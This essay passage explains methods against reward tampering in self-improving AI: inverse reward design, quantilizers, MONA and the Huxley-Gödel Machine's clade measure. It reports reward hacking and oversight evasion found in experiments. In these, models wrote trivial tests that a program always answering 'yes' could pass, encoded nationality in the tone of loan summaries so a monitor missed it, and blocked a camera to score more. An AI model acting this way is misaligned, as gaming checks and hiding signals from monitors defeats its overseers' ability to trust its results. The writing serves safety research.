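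Inverse reward design offers one answer to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that an agent can't tell whether its goal is the delivery or the number in the counter. The delivery robot can stay uncertain and choose actions that are good under both hypotheses, such as delivering parcels. Editing the counter is good under only one of them. But "parcels delivered" has to be among the hypotheses, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the method can't be expected to work if the prior contains nothing close to the true reward. Their version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, drops that restriction and requires only a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it.

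Caution can also rule out good outcomes. The robot avoids a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, because neither appeared in training. A self-improving system constantly creates new situations for itself, so the method could block many of its best rewrites. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that letting the robot ask the designer questions will help. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent seeking information about its goal may go too far, for example by interrogating the user forcefully.

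### Limiting how hard the system optimises

A quantilizer uses the imperfect score without always picking the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarised it in *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a base distribution *γ* over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random, in proportion to *γ*, from the top share *q*.

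Concentrating all the probability in the top tenth makes each of those actions ten times as likely as before, and every other action impossible. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under *γ*. If *c* is any cost that the utility function overlooks, and *c* is never negative, then

expected *c* under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected *c* under *γ*.

The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. Suppose the base distribution consists of rewrites a careful engineer might make to the robot. One in 10,000 of them corrupts the counter, which does 1,000 points of harm, and these corrupting rewrites get the highest scores.

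| Rule for choosing a rewrite | Chance of corrupting the counter | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any rewrite from the base distribution | 0.01% | 0.1 points |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1 point |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1% | 10 points |
| The highest score | 100% | 1,000 points |

Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. But the limit is only as good as the base distribution. If one engineer in ten would corrupt the counter, a choice from the top 10% corrupts it every time. The pavement shortcut may be common enough among human couriers to count as normal under *γ*.

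Repetition weakens the protection further, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A robot that draws 1,000 rewrites from the top 10% has a 63% chance of corrupting its counter at least once, compared with about 10% if it draws them from the base distribution. Each step of a harmful plan may become ten times as likely, so a three-step plan may become 1,000 times as likely.

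*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether quantilizers are worth using. A quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful, and it uses much more computing. For example, a system has to generate and score about 100 actions to find one in the top 1% by sampling. A designer who has a good model of careful engineers might do almost as well by sampling from the model directly.

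### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

Many exploits need preparation. The robot gains nothing on the day it loosens the counter's cover, but a great deal later. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the preparatory step, and SSA does something similar by crediting a change with all the reward that follows. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", prevents later reward from reinforcing the preparatory step.

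Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future reward. Under MONA, it maximises

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing the result. The robot can still learn to charge its battery before a long round, because its owner understands why that helps. It has no incentive to loosen the cover unless the owner approves of that. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under MONA has an incentive to influence only its present state, reward and approval.

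The MONA paper compares ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A judge scored whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. If every test for a prime-number checker uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" passes. The model's measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

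In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

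The monitor seems to have mattered little. When the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, the ordinary model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning it before training.

The third setting was a grid in which the agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the round when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task.

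The researchers designed these small settings to make multi-step hacking likely. The language models took only two steps per task, and the researchers told the programming model to write bad solutions at first so that it had something to learn. The results show that MONA can remove an incentive that ordinary training creates, but not how often multi-step hacking would arise in normal use.

Approval must also be independent of results. In the loan setting, when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, the trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. The agent may still try to mislead the overseer about the action being judged.

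MONA gives up good strategies as well as bad ones when the overseer doesn't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake and an overseer would probably not have approved. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. For a self-improving program, the drawback is more fundamental. Schmidhuber used reward rates because nobody could judge in advance every change that a program might make to itself, and MONA gives that job back to a person, or to another program that the person trusts.

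### Judging a rewrite by its descendants

By contrast, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped design, gives even more weight to what follows a change. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it grows a family tree of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The Darwin version favours parents with high test scores, which assumes that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption often fails, because some high-scoring agents have poor descendants and some mediocre agents have good ones. *Hyperagents* (2026) also identifies relying on this assumption as a limitation.

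They therefore judge an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this during the search, so the system estimates it as

(tests passed by the whole clade)/(tests taken by the whole clade).

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 2 and 1. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 8. A scores higher individually, but B's clade (B and its descendants) has passed 18 of 30 tests, compared with 9 of 30 for A's. The system is therefore more likely to create its next agent from B. It chooses partly at random, so a clade with few test results can still be chosen.

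The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. It gives each test to whichever agent looks promising, so a weak new agent can't use up a long series of tests, as it could in the Darwin version.

Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and another self-improving agent, SICA. Each system had a budget of 800 tests, but SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench.

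| System | Score on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Score on Polyglot | Processor hours (SWE-bench, Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | unfinished, 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231, 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517, 347 |

The saving in time is large, although part of it comes from running tests and rewrites in parallel. The gain in score is less certain, because the difference between 56.7% and 53.3% is only two of the 60 tasks.

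The evidence for the clade measure itself is somewhat better. Its correlation with the best later score among an agent's descendants was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.29 and 0.38 for the Darwin version's measure. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlations are closer, at 0.51 and 0.41.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of the benchmark, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 related tasks that the search had not used, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the final agent 40.1%, so a good part of the improvement seems to be real.

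SSA also credits a change with later gains, including gains from changes it made possible. But SSA has a single history, in which a December rush can make a useless change look good. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can give every agent the same tasks. It can also keep every agent in its tree, so it never has to remove a good new change to reach a bad old one, and an agent that scores badly can recover its standing if a descendant does well.

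Neither method escapes Goodhart's law, because the descendants take the same tests as their ancestor. Counting the whole clade reduces the effect of luck, since a high score is less likely to be chance over 30 results than over 10, but it doesn't correct for a flaw in the tests. Suppose agent C passes 5 of 10 tests, and a child finds a way to make every test report success. If two further descendants inherit the trick, the clade has passed 35 of 40 tests and looks far better than B's, so the system creates more agents from the line that cheats.

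Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable and that an agent's utility is its performance on the evaluation tasks, so it leaves out any difference between the score and what the designer wants. They acknowledge that agents designed by people or machines may fit a benchmark too closely.

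The seven criteria therefore protect against different failures:

| Criterion | Tampering | Mismeasurement | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of higher utility | Allows it if utility is the sum of reward inputs | Keeps any error in the utility function | Needs axioms and proofs that real software rarely permits |
| Present reward function | Removes the incentive to change the function to get more reward, but not to fake its inputs | Keeps any error in the function | Needs an agent that predicts and scores future states |
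| Model-based utility | Removes the incentive to fake inputs if the goal matches the right part of the model | Depends on the specification | Hard to specify for a model the agent has yet to learn |
| Inverse reward design | Discourages it if the true goal is among the hypotheses | Helps where new situations reveal the error | Tested in small grids, and blocks good novelties too |
| Quantilizer | Makes it at most 1/*q* times as likely per choice as under the base distribution | Limits expected harm by the same factor | Needs a safe base distribution and weakens with repetition |
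| MONA | Removes the incentive for plans of several steps, but not for single steps | Depends on the overseer's judgement | Worked in three small settings, but needs approval of each step |
| Clade metaproductivity | Rewards tricks that descendants inherit | Reduces luck, but keeps flaws in the tests | Already works for coding agents |
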